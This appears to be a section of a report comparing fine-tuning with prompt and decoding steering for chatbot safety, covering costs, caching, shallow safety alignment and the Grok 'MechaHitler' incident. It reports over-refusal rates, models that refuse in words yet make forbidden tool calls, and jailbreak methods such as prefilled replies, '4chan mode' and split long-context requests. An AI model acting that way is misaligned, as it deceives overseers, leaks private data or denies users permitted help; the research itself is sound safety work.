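People who label toxic dialogue have to read it and often write it too. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3 write the unsafe side of the dialogues in ProsocialDialog, partly to spare their workers from writing it themselves.

Ganguli and colleagues took several precautions after interviewing professionals who manage the moderation of harmful content. They warned workers about the material, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. The reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview each transcript and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour regardless of output, because quotas can add to the stress. They could also talk to each other and to the researchers in a shared chat channel.

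The researchers then asked the reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for both "afraid" and "ashamed", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". Some reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the task.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about annotation in general. The results come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing could have stopped or ignored the survey. The reviewers also had better pay and more control than a contractor may offer. Someone who labels descriptions of violence or abuse all day, and can't skip any, could have a different experience.

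*Safe RLHF* reports that its workers had eight-hour days, free weekends and regular in-person meetings to reduce stress, but not how they felt. The price of the data should include such precautions, and the usual figures per example don't show whether a developer has paid for them.

### What the examples leave out

Even a large and expensive collection can miss important kinds of abuse. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects what a small group of people thought of trying. The researchers found attacks missing from it. For instance, they could get one chatbot to produce offensive text by asking it to enter "4chan mode", after a web forum known for abuse. None of the crowdworkers tried to get harmful computer code, although the models could write code.

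The choice of workers also limits what a dataset covers. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25. A group like this may not know teenagers' latest insults, or may miss a remark that only its targets would recognise as abuse. Anthropic recruited all its workers in the United States, and all the data in the Banerjee study is in English. To cover another language properly, a developer needs people who know its slurs and its politics, so it has to pay for recruitment and instructions again for each language.

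Collecting more conversations at random is an inefficient way to solve this problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain coded insult. A random collection the size of Anthropic's would contain about four examples. To get 100, the developer would need a million conversations, which would cost $1.3 million at $1.30 each. If the developer already knew about the insult, it could pay workers $130 for 100 examples.

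Coverage is therefore a bigger problem than price or quantity, at least for a developer with a reasonable budget. A few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model the general behaviour, and paying people to label them is a small part of the cost of building a chatbot. Finding out which insults, languages and situations the examples should include is much harder. Examples written by a model are cheaper, but someone still has to know which ones to ask for.

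## What steering costs per reply, and when fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning and steering differ in when the money is spent, as well as in the price of the examples. A developer who fine-tunes pays for dialogues and training once per version of the chatbot. An operator who steers a frozen model pays little at the start but slightly more for every reply. Steering is therefore cheaper for a chatbot that few people use, and fine-tuning is cheaper for a busy one.

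### The break-even point

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper after n replies, where

n = (N × c + T) ÷ (k × p)

N is the number of hand-labelled dialogues, c is the price of each, T is the cost of the training run, k is the number of tokens steering adds to each prompt, and p is the price per token. The formula assumes that both methods make the chatbot equally safe, as demonstrations and fine-tuning roughly did in Meade and colleagues' tests.

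A set of 8,000 dialogues, about the size of SaFeRDialogues, costs $10,400 at the labour price of $1.30 per dialogue that Banerjee and colleagues used. Ten safety demonstrations add about 1,000 tokens to a prompt, which costs $0.0005 per reply at an assumed $0.50 per million tokens. Ignoring T, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after about 21 million replies (10,400 ÷ 0.0005).

Ignoring T is reasonable. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells training as a service, charges $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights (*Models & Pricing*). If the dialogues average 300 tokens and the model goes through them three times, training costs $3.17. The same training would cost about $230 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. These figures cover only computing, and the staff time needed to test a new version probably costs much more.

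On the same list, Qwen3-8B costs $0.195 per million prompt tokens. At that price, ten demonstrations cost $0.000195 per reply, and the break-even point rises to 53 million replies. The break-even point is much lower for more expensive models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* prices GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million prompt tokens and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8, so their break-even points would be 5.2 million and 1.3 million replies. These two results are hypothetical because the fine-tuning prices on OpenAI's list cover only GPT-4.1 and its mini version.

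The cost of steering a reply depends as much on the length of the prompt as on the price per token. Askell and colleagues' 14 conversations take up roughly 6,000 tokens and would bring the break-even point on Qwen3-8B down to about 9 million replies. GrounDial's three one-sentence rules take up about 30 tokens, so an operator could add them to 1.8 billion prompts for the price of the hand-labelled dialogues.

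### Cheaper labels and repeated training

The table shows the break-even point on Qwen3-8B at different label prices. The last column assumes the developer retrains the model four times and buys 8,000 new dialogues each time.

| Source of the dialogues | Price of each | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public dataset | $0 | 16,000 replies | 65,000 replies |
| Written by a model | $0.02 | 0.8 million | 3.3 million |
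| People, labour only | $1.30 | 53 million | 213 million |
| People, with engineering and computing | $15 | 615 million | 2.5 billion |

The price of labels affects the break-even point far more than anything else in the formula. If a public dataset such as ProsocialDialog is good enough, fine-tuning becomes cheaper than steering after 16,000 replies, which a modest website might reach in a week. Running costs are therefore mostly a reason not to buy new human labels, and a much weaker reason not to fine-tune.

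The critics' case is stronger when training has to be repeated. A developer who buys new dialogues every three months has to answer 53 million messages each quarter to break even. A prompt can also need new examples, but ten of them cost $13.

Developers sometimes have to run a new round because a provider retires their model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, and GPT-4.1 is due to close on January 14, 2027. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on a single day in June 2026. A developer who moves to a new model can usually reuse hand-written replies, so the round may cost little more than T, although preference data may need replacing. Training an open model offers some protection. Many services train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) notes that customers can copy the adapter to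 their own machines.

A fine-tuned model can also cost more to run, which the formula doesn't include. Together AI, a cloud service for open models, charges by the minute to host a fine-tuned model on a dedicated endpoint, whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose one graphics processor rents for $4 an hour, or $96 a day. At the Qwen3-8B prices, a 100-token reply to a 200-token conversation, with ten demonstrations, costs about $0.0003. Even if the labels were free, a chatbot would need to send about 330,000 replies a day before renting the processor became cheaper than paying by the token.

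### Why a fixed prompt is cheaper than a retrieved one

A model computes a set of internal numbers for every token in the prompt, which it uses to write its answer. With prompt caching, the provider stores these numbers and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol, so ten demonstrations cost $0.0001 per reply instead of $0.002.

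The provider can reuse its work on an earlier prompt only up to the first token that differs. A fixed safety prompt at the start matches for every user, but demonstrations retrieved for each message mostly don't. Even prompts built from Meade and colleagues' collection of just ten conversations would often fail to match, because their retriever changes the order from message to message. The order hardly affected safety, so an operator could keep it the same for every message.

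Retrieved demonstrations can also make the rest of the prompt more expensive. Suppose a chat on GPT-6.2 Sol contains 3,000 stored tokens. If the program puts 1,000 tokens of new demonstrations before them, the model must process the whole chat again at full price. The extra cost is $0.0077 for that reply, nearly four times the price of the demonstrations alone. Placing the demonstrations after the earlier conversation avoids this reprocessing.

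OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models have a separate field for instructions, which they process after the conversation. This field suits retrieved demonstrations because changing them leaves the earlier text reusable. A fixed safety prompt is better placed elsewhere, because OpenAI charges full price for this field every time, even if the text never changes.

Short prompts don't qualify for caching. On OpenAI's recent models the minimum is 1,024 tokens, so ten demonstrations totalling 1,000 tokens would fall just short if they were the only reusable text. Over 10,000 replies on GPT-6.2 Sol, the demonstrations would cost $20. Adding 24 tokens of useful text would cut the cost to about $1, provided the cached copy never expired.

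The stored copy expires if too few people use the chatbot. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for at least 30 minutes, and each reuse extends the period. The operator of a chatbot that receives one message an hour could therefore pay the extra 25% every time and save nothing. OpenAI also offers 12-hour storage at 2.5 times the normal price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists five minutes of storage at 1.25 times the normal price and one hour at twice the normal price.

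The next table shows how caching moves the break-even point for $10,400 of labels and 1,000 prompt tokens. It ignores training and storage charges.

| Model | Full price per million tokens | Break-even with retrieved examples | Cached price per million tokens | Break-even with a fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | 104 million | $0.01 | 1,040 million |
| Qwen3-8B | $0.195 | 53 million | $0.039 | 267 million |
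| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | 5.2 million | $0.10 | 104 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | 1.3 million | $0.40 | 26 million |

Caching also makes replies start sooner. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says it can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80%.

### Delay and extra computing

Methods that act during decoding may add no prompt tokens, but they need more computation per reply. Self-Debias, for example, runs the model at least twice for every token. A separate safety classifier is fairly cheap by comparison. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4 at $0.20 per million tokens, so checking a 300-token exchange costs $0.00006, less than a third of the price of ten uncached demonstrations on Qwen3-8B.

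Saglam and Kalogerias timed TIDE, which searches for safer input embeddings, against RAD, which rewards safer tokens. Each model wrote 20-token continuations of difficult sentence openings:

| Model | TIDE, average | TIDE, median | RAD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.99 s | 3.25 s | 1.00 s |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.93 s | 1.96 s | 1.16 s |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.54 s | 2.25 s | 1.17 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.42 s | 1.63 s | 0.61 s |

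On Llama, TIDE took about nine times as long as RAD on average, though a few difficult prompts account for much of the gap. Easier prompts needed only about one round of searching. These times are for 20 tokens, or about a sentence, so a full chatbot reply would take longer. TIDE also has to score a finished continuation before accepting it, so the user can't start reading while the model writes. The researchers didn't report times for the unsteered models, so it is unclear how much of RAD's one second comes from steering.

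TIDE does more computation than its delay suggests, because the processor handles all the continuations in a round together. On Llama, each round needs 17 continuations and a reply takes 3.15 rounds on average, which makes about 54 continuations per reply. If each were 100 tokens long and cost as much as on Qwen3-8B, the search would add about $0.003 to a reply, roughly 16 times the price of ten uncached demonstrations. Fine-tuning would then become cheaper after about 3 million difficult messages. At higher temperatures, TIDE needs several continuations for each measurement, which increases the cost further.

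### Steering methods that need training

Some methods that steer during decoding also require training beforehand. *UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) compared the preparation time for several methods on GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, using one A100 graphics processor. DExperts took 23.5 hours because it required training a toxic version of each model to steer away from. LM-Steer, which alters token embeddings during decoding, took 2.7 hours.

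At $4 an hour, 23.5 hours of processor time costs $94, which hardly affects the break-even point. An operator may have to repeat the work for each new model, which matters more. The best steering strength also varied between models. A setting of 1.8 raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B's text from 17 to 26, but that of GPT-2 XL's from 17 to 69. DExperts can be much quicker to prepare, and Liu and colleagues' training run took three minutes. But Lu and colleagues used a full-sized toxic model each time, which also means running two large models for every reply.

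Lu and colleagues' own method, UniDetox, uses the same kind of contrast as DExperts but moves its effect into the weights:

1. They train GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to make a toxic version.
2. A program generates 640 short texts, favouring tokens that the original GPT-2 XL finds more likely than the toxic version does. It excludes tokens that the original considers very unlikely, since the text would otherwise become incoherent.
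3. They fine-tune any model they want to make safer on these texts.

The texts look ordinary. One is about a football coach and another about a motorcycle trip. The score of a text x in the second step is

s(x) = log p_original(x) − log p_toxic(x)

To a first approximation, training on a high-scoring text moves a model's weights in the opposite direction to the change that turned the original into the toxic version. Texts made with GPT-2 XL also worked on the other three models, so the researchers needed only one toxic version. Training it took 2.5 hours, and the remaining fine-tuning took 1.9 hours.

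UniDetox's stronger setting cut the share of hateful prompts that led LLaMA2-7B to at least one toxic continuation from 58% to 29%, while DExperts cut it to 45%. But UniDetox also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 41.7% to 36.3%, compared with 39.7% under DExperts, and made its text more repetitive. Running UniDetox takes little extra compute because the steered model needs no second model afterwards, but the damage to the model's general ability affects every reply.

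Context distillation can similarly save money for operators who use prompts, by training the prompt's effect into the model's weights. On Qwen3-8B, generating 8,000 replies with ten demonstrations in the prompt would cost about $2.40, and training on those replies without the demonstrations would cost about $3.20. The operator would recover these costs after roughly 29,000 replies. An operator who can train a model can therefore start with a prompt and distil it later, without buying 8,000 labels.

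### Which operators save money

For a small firm that rents a model, a fixed prompt is almost always cheapest. At 10,000 replies a day on GPT-6.2 Sol, ten cached demonstrations cost $365 a year, and retrieved ones cost $7,300. The labels for fine-tuning would cost $10,400, and a dedicated processor for an open model would cost another $35,000 a year. A prompt may also be the firm's only option, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, and most decoding methods need token probabilities or embeddings that a rented service may not provide. Existing OpenAI customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

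A developer with a billion users is in the opposite position. If each user sends one message a day, ten cached demonstrations would cost $100,000 a day at GPT-6.2 Sol's list price. Fine-tuning the model instead would recover the $10,400 spent on labelling in two and a half hours. Its own computing presumably costs the developer less than the list price, but even at a tenth of that price, recovering the money would take only about a day. The developer can afford to fine-tune repeatedly and to buy far better labels than the ones in this example. A prompt still makes sense as a temporary correction while the next version is in training.

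Steering would save a publisher of open weights money, because the publisher doesn't pay for other people's replies. But it can't make anyone use a safety prompt or a decoding program, and each person who does use one has to pay for it. Fine-tuning costs the publisher $10,400 once and adds nothing to anyone's running costs. The users of a popular model can easily generate more than 53 million replies between them, the point at which fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall than steering.

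## Which approach holds up against new abuse, long conversations and later changes

Low running costs matter little if the safety doesn't last. People who download an open model often train it further for their own work, and this can weaken its safety even when their data is harmless. Critics of fine-tuning add that it protects only against the kinds of abuse in its labelled examples. Its defenders reply that a user or a careless operator can easily override a prompt, and there is good evidence for both complaints.

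### Safety that depends on the first few words

The opening of a reply strongly affects the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes little except the opening. They call this shallow safety alignment. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

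They then tested the version of Llama 2 that had only been pretrained, which gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to start with an apology. The researchers also found that the two versions' token probabilities in harmful answers differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

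The probability of a complete harmful reply is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

where x is the request and h₁ to hₙ are the tokens of the reply. Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful reply then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model passes an ordinary safety test. But if something gets the model past the first token, the rest follows with a probability of 0.9.

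Attackers can get past safety fine-tuning by supplying the first words of the reply themselves, by adding text that makes the model more likely to agree, or by sampling many replies at unusual settings. Qi and colleagues tested the first method by starting a chat model's replies with part of a harmful answer. The model went on to give harmful help in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens of the answer and 57.0% when given 40.

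More hand-labelled dialogues of the usual kind wouldn't fix this, because nobody writing an example reply would naturally begin with dangerous advice and then break off to refuse. Qi and colleagues built 256 artificial examples that do this and trained the chat model on them along with ordinary instructions. The two figures fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a small loss of helpfulness. Attacks that add specially optimised text to the request still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

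*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and concludes that training should teach the model to recover at any point in a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safety decision near the start, but replaces the stock refusal with a written assessment and an explicit decision, which controls the rest of the reply. Training then changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, so an attacker has more to get past than a two-word apology.

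Steering can also help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally starts a chatbot's turn partway through a reply, then reads the model's internal numbers at that point. They separate harmful replies from harmless ones much better than the numbers at the last ordinary token, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer that can still be identified as harmful from its internal numbers.

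Shallow training may matter less for toxic agreement, because a reply such as "They sure do" ends within the first few tokens, which training changes most. This is only a guess, since all these tests concern dangerous requests.

### What later training can undo

Shallow safety is also easy to erase. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on several kinds of data and measured how often it then gave harmful replies. The last column gives the results for a method that protects the first five tokens.

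| Further training data | Before | After ordinary training | After protected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The protection multiplies each token's effect on the weights by

w = 2σ(β × [log p_old − log p_new])

where p_old is the probability that the original chat model gives the training token, p_new is the current probability, and β sets the strength of the protection. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w = 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.12, so the token has little further effect. With β = 0.1, used from the sixth token on, w is still 0.93.

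The protection reduced performance only slightly on the first two harmless tasks, but it lowered accuracy in mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. The damage to safety from training on harmless data also depended on the model. A Gemma model trained on the same three tasks never gave harmful replies more than 2.9% of the time.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. Models that had given almost no harmful replies gave them up to 85.7% of the time after training on just 100 harmless examples. The damage was similar whether the researchers chose the examples that pulled the weights most against safety, those that did so least, or a random set. This is evidence against the popular explanation that a few unusual examples with a strong pull against safety cause the damage.

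To find out what had changed, they converted the internal numbers at each layer into token scores and computed a margin:

m = (highest score of any refusal token) − (highest score of any complying token)

In the safety-trained model, the refusal scores rose above the complying scores in the late layers, so the model refused. After the harmless training, the refusal scores still rose from layer to layer, but the complying scores rose earlier and further, and stayed higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognise a harmful request but no longer connects this to a refusal.

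This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored refusals, and supplying a refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful replies without any training. Training only a small adapter instead of all the weights reduced the early damage, but the benefit shrank with more new data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible causes, including a pull back towards pretraining and the similarity between the new data and the safety data.

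Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words instead of the first few positions. They run a safety-trained model and its pretrained version on the same safe replies to harmful requests, and find the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide". During further training, they penalise changes to the probabilities of these tokens, wherever they occur in a reply.

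The table shows how often a Qwen 2.5 model gave harmful replies after it was trained to sort news articles by topic. Before this training, the rate was 7.0%.

| Harmful examples in the new data | Ordinary training | First tokens protected | 50 words protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 93.0% | 42.5% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |

Protecting the 50 words worked best when the data contained harmful examples, and accuracy on the news task stayed within about two points of ordinary training. Purely harmless data (top row) did almost no damage. This differs from Guo and colleagues' result, perhaps because Wang and colleagues trained only a small adapter. The task may matter too, since sorting news gives a model much less practice in complying with open requests than general instructions do. Developers can't assume that harmless data is safe to train on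 or that it will ruin the model, so they need to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

This method mostly protects words that help a model refuse. It might not protect the different words a model needs to disagree with a remark about women at work.

An operator who only prompts or steers a frozen model doesn't cause this kind of damage, but can inherit it from whoever trained the model. The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, for example, amplifies a model's existing safety, so it would have less to amplify in a damaged model.

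### Harm spread over a long text

A model may learn to refuse harmful requests in the form its training examples took, but fail to recognise the same requests in a new form. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this with 100 harmful requests and 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split each request into pieces and ended the message with a neutral question. In some tests they scattered the pieces through up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text.

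When the request appeared openly, the models avoided fulfilling it almost every time in a short message and 94.5% of the time in the longest. When they had to infer it from the pieces, they avoided fulfilling it 55.6% of the time in a short message and 41.9% in the longest. Across all lengths, the rate dropped less for harassment and bullying requests than for other categories, from 97.0% to 62.0%, but there were only 11 of these requests.

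When harmless requests were split in the same way, GPT-oss-20b identified what the user wanted at least 95% of the time, so the models' failures did not come from losing track of the pieces. Longer reasoning raised GPT-oss-120b's share of safe replies from 27.0% at the lowest setting to 80.4% at the highest. These results support the critics' complaint that safety training doesn't fully carry over to unfamiliar forms of harm.

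The researchers then used a system prompt to ask three of the models to consider the potential harm of the combined information before answering. They also tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two versions of the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with extra safety training. The table shows how often the models replied safely to the split requests and how often they refused harmless ones, before and after each treatment.

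| Model | Treatment | Safe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | Safety prompt | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Safety prompt | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Safety prompt | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SafePATH training | 34.2% → 82.3% | 1.6% → 41.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 training | 34.2% → 55.0% | 1.6% → 36.4% |

A few sentences of instruction made all three models much safer, even in long texts. In one of the hardest versions of the test, with 64,000 tokens, the instructions raised GPT-4.1's share of safe replies from 13% to 67%. This is strong evidence that safety prompts can make a meaningful difference.

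But the prompt describes the trick that the test uses. The result therefore fits Meade and colleagues' argument for quick correction, and is weaker evidence about abuse that nobody has thought of. The three models also already had safety training, so the prompt added to that training rather than replacing it.

Fu and colleagues put each long text into a single message, so their test can't show whether a safety instruction becomes less effective after dozens of turns. They also leave open whether their findings apply when an attacker can adapt from one turn to the next. There is some reason to worry, because Xu, Chang and colleagues' warnings often failed against attacks spread over several messages. Operators of companion chatbots, whose users may talk for hours, should test their prompts on conversations of that length.

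### The Grok incident

In July 2025, a change to its prompt caused Grok, xAI's chatbot, to post antisemitic remarks on the social network X, where it answers users' posts. It also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

According to xAI's account, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. It accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI tested variations of the prompt to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the three it identified:

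- The first told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values. They also made it reinforce whatever leanings a user had already brought out, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. This is the yea-sayer effect, produced here by a prompt. Two of the three lines concern only style and would look harmless to most reviewers. An instruction to match the user's tone becomes dangerous only when the user is hateful.

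xAI took the chatbot offline, removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new prompt. With a frozen model and a faulty prompt, the repair needed no new dialogues and no training run. Supporters of prompting can fairly count this in their favour. But the same flexibility had allowed one late-evening update to undo Grok's good behaviour, and whatever safety training the model had did not prevent it.

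A correction made only in a prompt can be lost when someone writes a new prompt. PolitiFact reports that xAI had already made another change to Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that a similar line appears in the prompt for Grok 4.

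It is also unclear how much of the fault lay in the prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. That explanation suited xAI, since a prompt is easier to replace than a model. However, Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces a July 12 post in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

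A prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly without overcoming everything the model learned in training. When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and called itself MechaHitler again. Willison records that xAI then adjusted the prompt again. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests by the newspaper, which found that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

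Operators should treat a change of prompt like a new version of the model, by testing the new prompt on hateful conversations before release and keeping the previous one ready to restore.

### The cost to harmless conversations

Any of these approaches can make a chatbot refuse too much. In Fu and colleagues' results, the two trained models refused well over a third of harmless requests, while the three prompted models refused at most 13.3%. The comparison is uneven, though, because the trained models were versions of one small model and were tested on a different set of harmless requests.

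The low refusal rate under Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards shows that training doesn't have to do this much damage. The effect of a prompt also varies between models. The same instruction made GPT-5.2 refuse almost six times as many harmless requests and made GPT-4.1 refuse slightly fewer. An operator has to measure the effect on its current model and again after switching to another.

In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) found one cause of over-refusal and a way to correct it during decoding. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on expert preference labels, first for helpfulness and then for safety. They then fed it prompts of random tokens, which can't contain a harmful request. Safety training had still raised the scores of words such as "Sorry" at the start of the reply, which showed that the model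 had learned to favour refusal whatever the user wrote.

The correction works like this:

1. A program runs 500 random prompts through the model as it was before and after safety training.
2. For each of the first 20 positions in the reply, it averages the change in every token's raw score. The average, b, is the bias at that position.
3. When the model answers a real user, the program subtracts b from the raw scores before converting them into probabilities.

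Suppose a user asks how to kill weeds, and the model gives "Sorry" a raw score of 3 and "Sure" a score of 2. If these were the only options, it would refuse 73% of the time. Suppose also that safety training raised "Sorry" by 2 on random prompts and left "Sure" alone. The correction subtracts that 2, so "Sorry" drops to 1 and the chance of a refusal falls to 27%. For a request to hurt someone, "Sorry" might drop from 8 to 6. If "Sure" again scored 2, the model would still refuse 98% of the time.

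GPT-4 compared the model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an earlier version. The corrected model won 67% of the comparisons, up from 59%, and remained about as safe. The method removes only part of the problem, because some answers were still unhelpful after losing their negative opening.

Better labels alone might not have prevented the bias. Tran and colleagues removed nearly 2,000 replies with negative openings from the training data and retrained the model, but a similar bias appeared. Here decoding supplements fine-tuning, correcting a side effect while keeping most of the benefit.

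There is less evidence about over-refusal when steering itself provides the safety, because the tests by Saglam and Kalogerias could not detect it. Tran and colleagues' results suggest measuring instead whether the chatbot answers ordinary requests and whether its answers are useful.

### Safe words and unsafe actions

Many chatbots can now make tool calls, which are instructions to other programs to look up records, change files or post messages. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in words also refrains from carrying it out. They gave six models access to simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and tried to get the models to retrieve private or restricted data.

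Each model worked under three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use its tools. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
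| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The safety prompt helped every model, but in 219 of about 4,500 attempts under that prompt, a model refused in its written reply and made the forbidden call anyway. A test that checked only the reply would have counted these attempts as refusals.

Cartagena and Teixeira think Claude's safety comes mostly from training, because its results varied by only 21 points between prompts, compared with 57 for GPT-5.2. But Claude's advantage came mainly from using tools less often. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of tests, and in the tests where a model used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

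The study concerns private data, not toxicity, but the same gap between what a model says and what it does could matter for a chatbot that runs a social media account. It might tell a user that it won't insult someone, then post the insult anyway. Hand-labelled dialogues that contain only replies don't show a model which actions to avoid, and a safety prompt doesn't prevent all forbidden tool calls.

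The researchers also tried a separate program that checked each call against fixed rules and blocked the forbidden ones. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but under the neutral prompt their replies exposed private data 6 to 31 percentage points less often. This protection doesn't depend on the model's training or prompt, but it covers only actions that someone has written a rule against.

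## How much human judgement the alternatives still depend on

The alternatives to hand-labelled dialogues also use human judgement at some point. Somebody has to write the rules that block a forbidden tool call, for example. Often people did the work years earlier for another project, so the price of the new method doesn't include their labour. Critics of hand labelling may still be right that their methods need less human judgement, but how much less depends on what people supplied and on whether a new language or a new kind of abuse would require more.

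### Where the human work comes in

The Perspective API, the toxicity scorer run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has the largest collection of labels. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes 38 million training records, all labelled by human annotators, in 18 languages with a heavy skew towards English. The table compares this with the human work behind the other methods. Its last column is an estimate based on how each method works.

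| Alternative | What people supplied | Roughly how much | Needed for a new harm or language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved demonstrations | Safe replies from ProsocialDialog | 42,304 conversations, though ten already helped | A few examples per harm; native speakers for a language |
| Rules of thumb in GrounDial | One-sentence norms from ProsocialDialog | 6,868 rules | One sentence per harm; new rules where customs differ |
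| Decoding classifiers and expert models | Toxicity ratings of online comments | About 1.6 million comments for DExperts, though 650 toxic ones worked well | Several hundred labelled examples |
| Moderation scorers such as Perspective | Toxicity ratings of comments | 38 million records | New ratings, and retraining by the provider |
| Written policies | The policy, plus expert judgements to train the model that reads it | About a page of policy for each use | A new rule, and speakers of the language to test it |
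| Labelling models | Principles, prompts and some comparisons | For Constitutional AI, 16 principles, 42,496 prompts and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | New instructions and a small labelled test set |

Self-Debias comes closest to avoiding human labels, because it needs only a one-sentence description of each fault. Most other decoding methods draw on the same few collections of human-labelled text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes 1.8 million online comments that crowdworkers rated from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic" under Perspective's guidelines. DExperts and the method for rewriting toxic text in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) both learned from this collection.

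A model trained on human-written rules of thumb can also write new ones. Kim and colleagues used Canary, the rule-writing model they had trained on ProsocialDialog, to add rules to GPT-3's prompt. On a sample from 600 test conversations, judges preferred replies written with the rules two to three times as often as replies written without them. GPT-3 with these rules matched Instruct GPT-3 overall, although OpenAI had given Instruct GPT-3 much more training. But Canary sometimes wrote irrelevant rules, so an operator would still need people to check them.

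### What reuse saves

Shared data costs money only once, whether developers use it for fine-tuning or for the alternatives, so this saving doesn't favour the alternatives. A rating that a crowdworker gave an abusive comment years ago can help train or steer a new model at no further charge, and nobody has to read the comment again.

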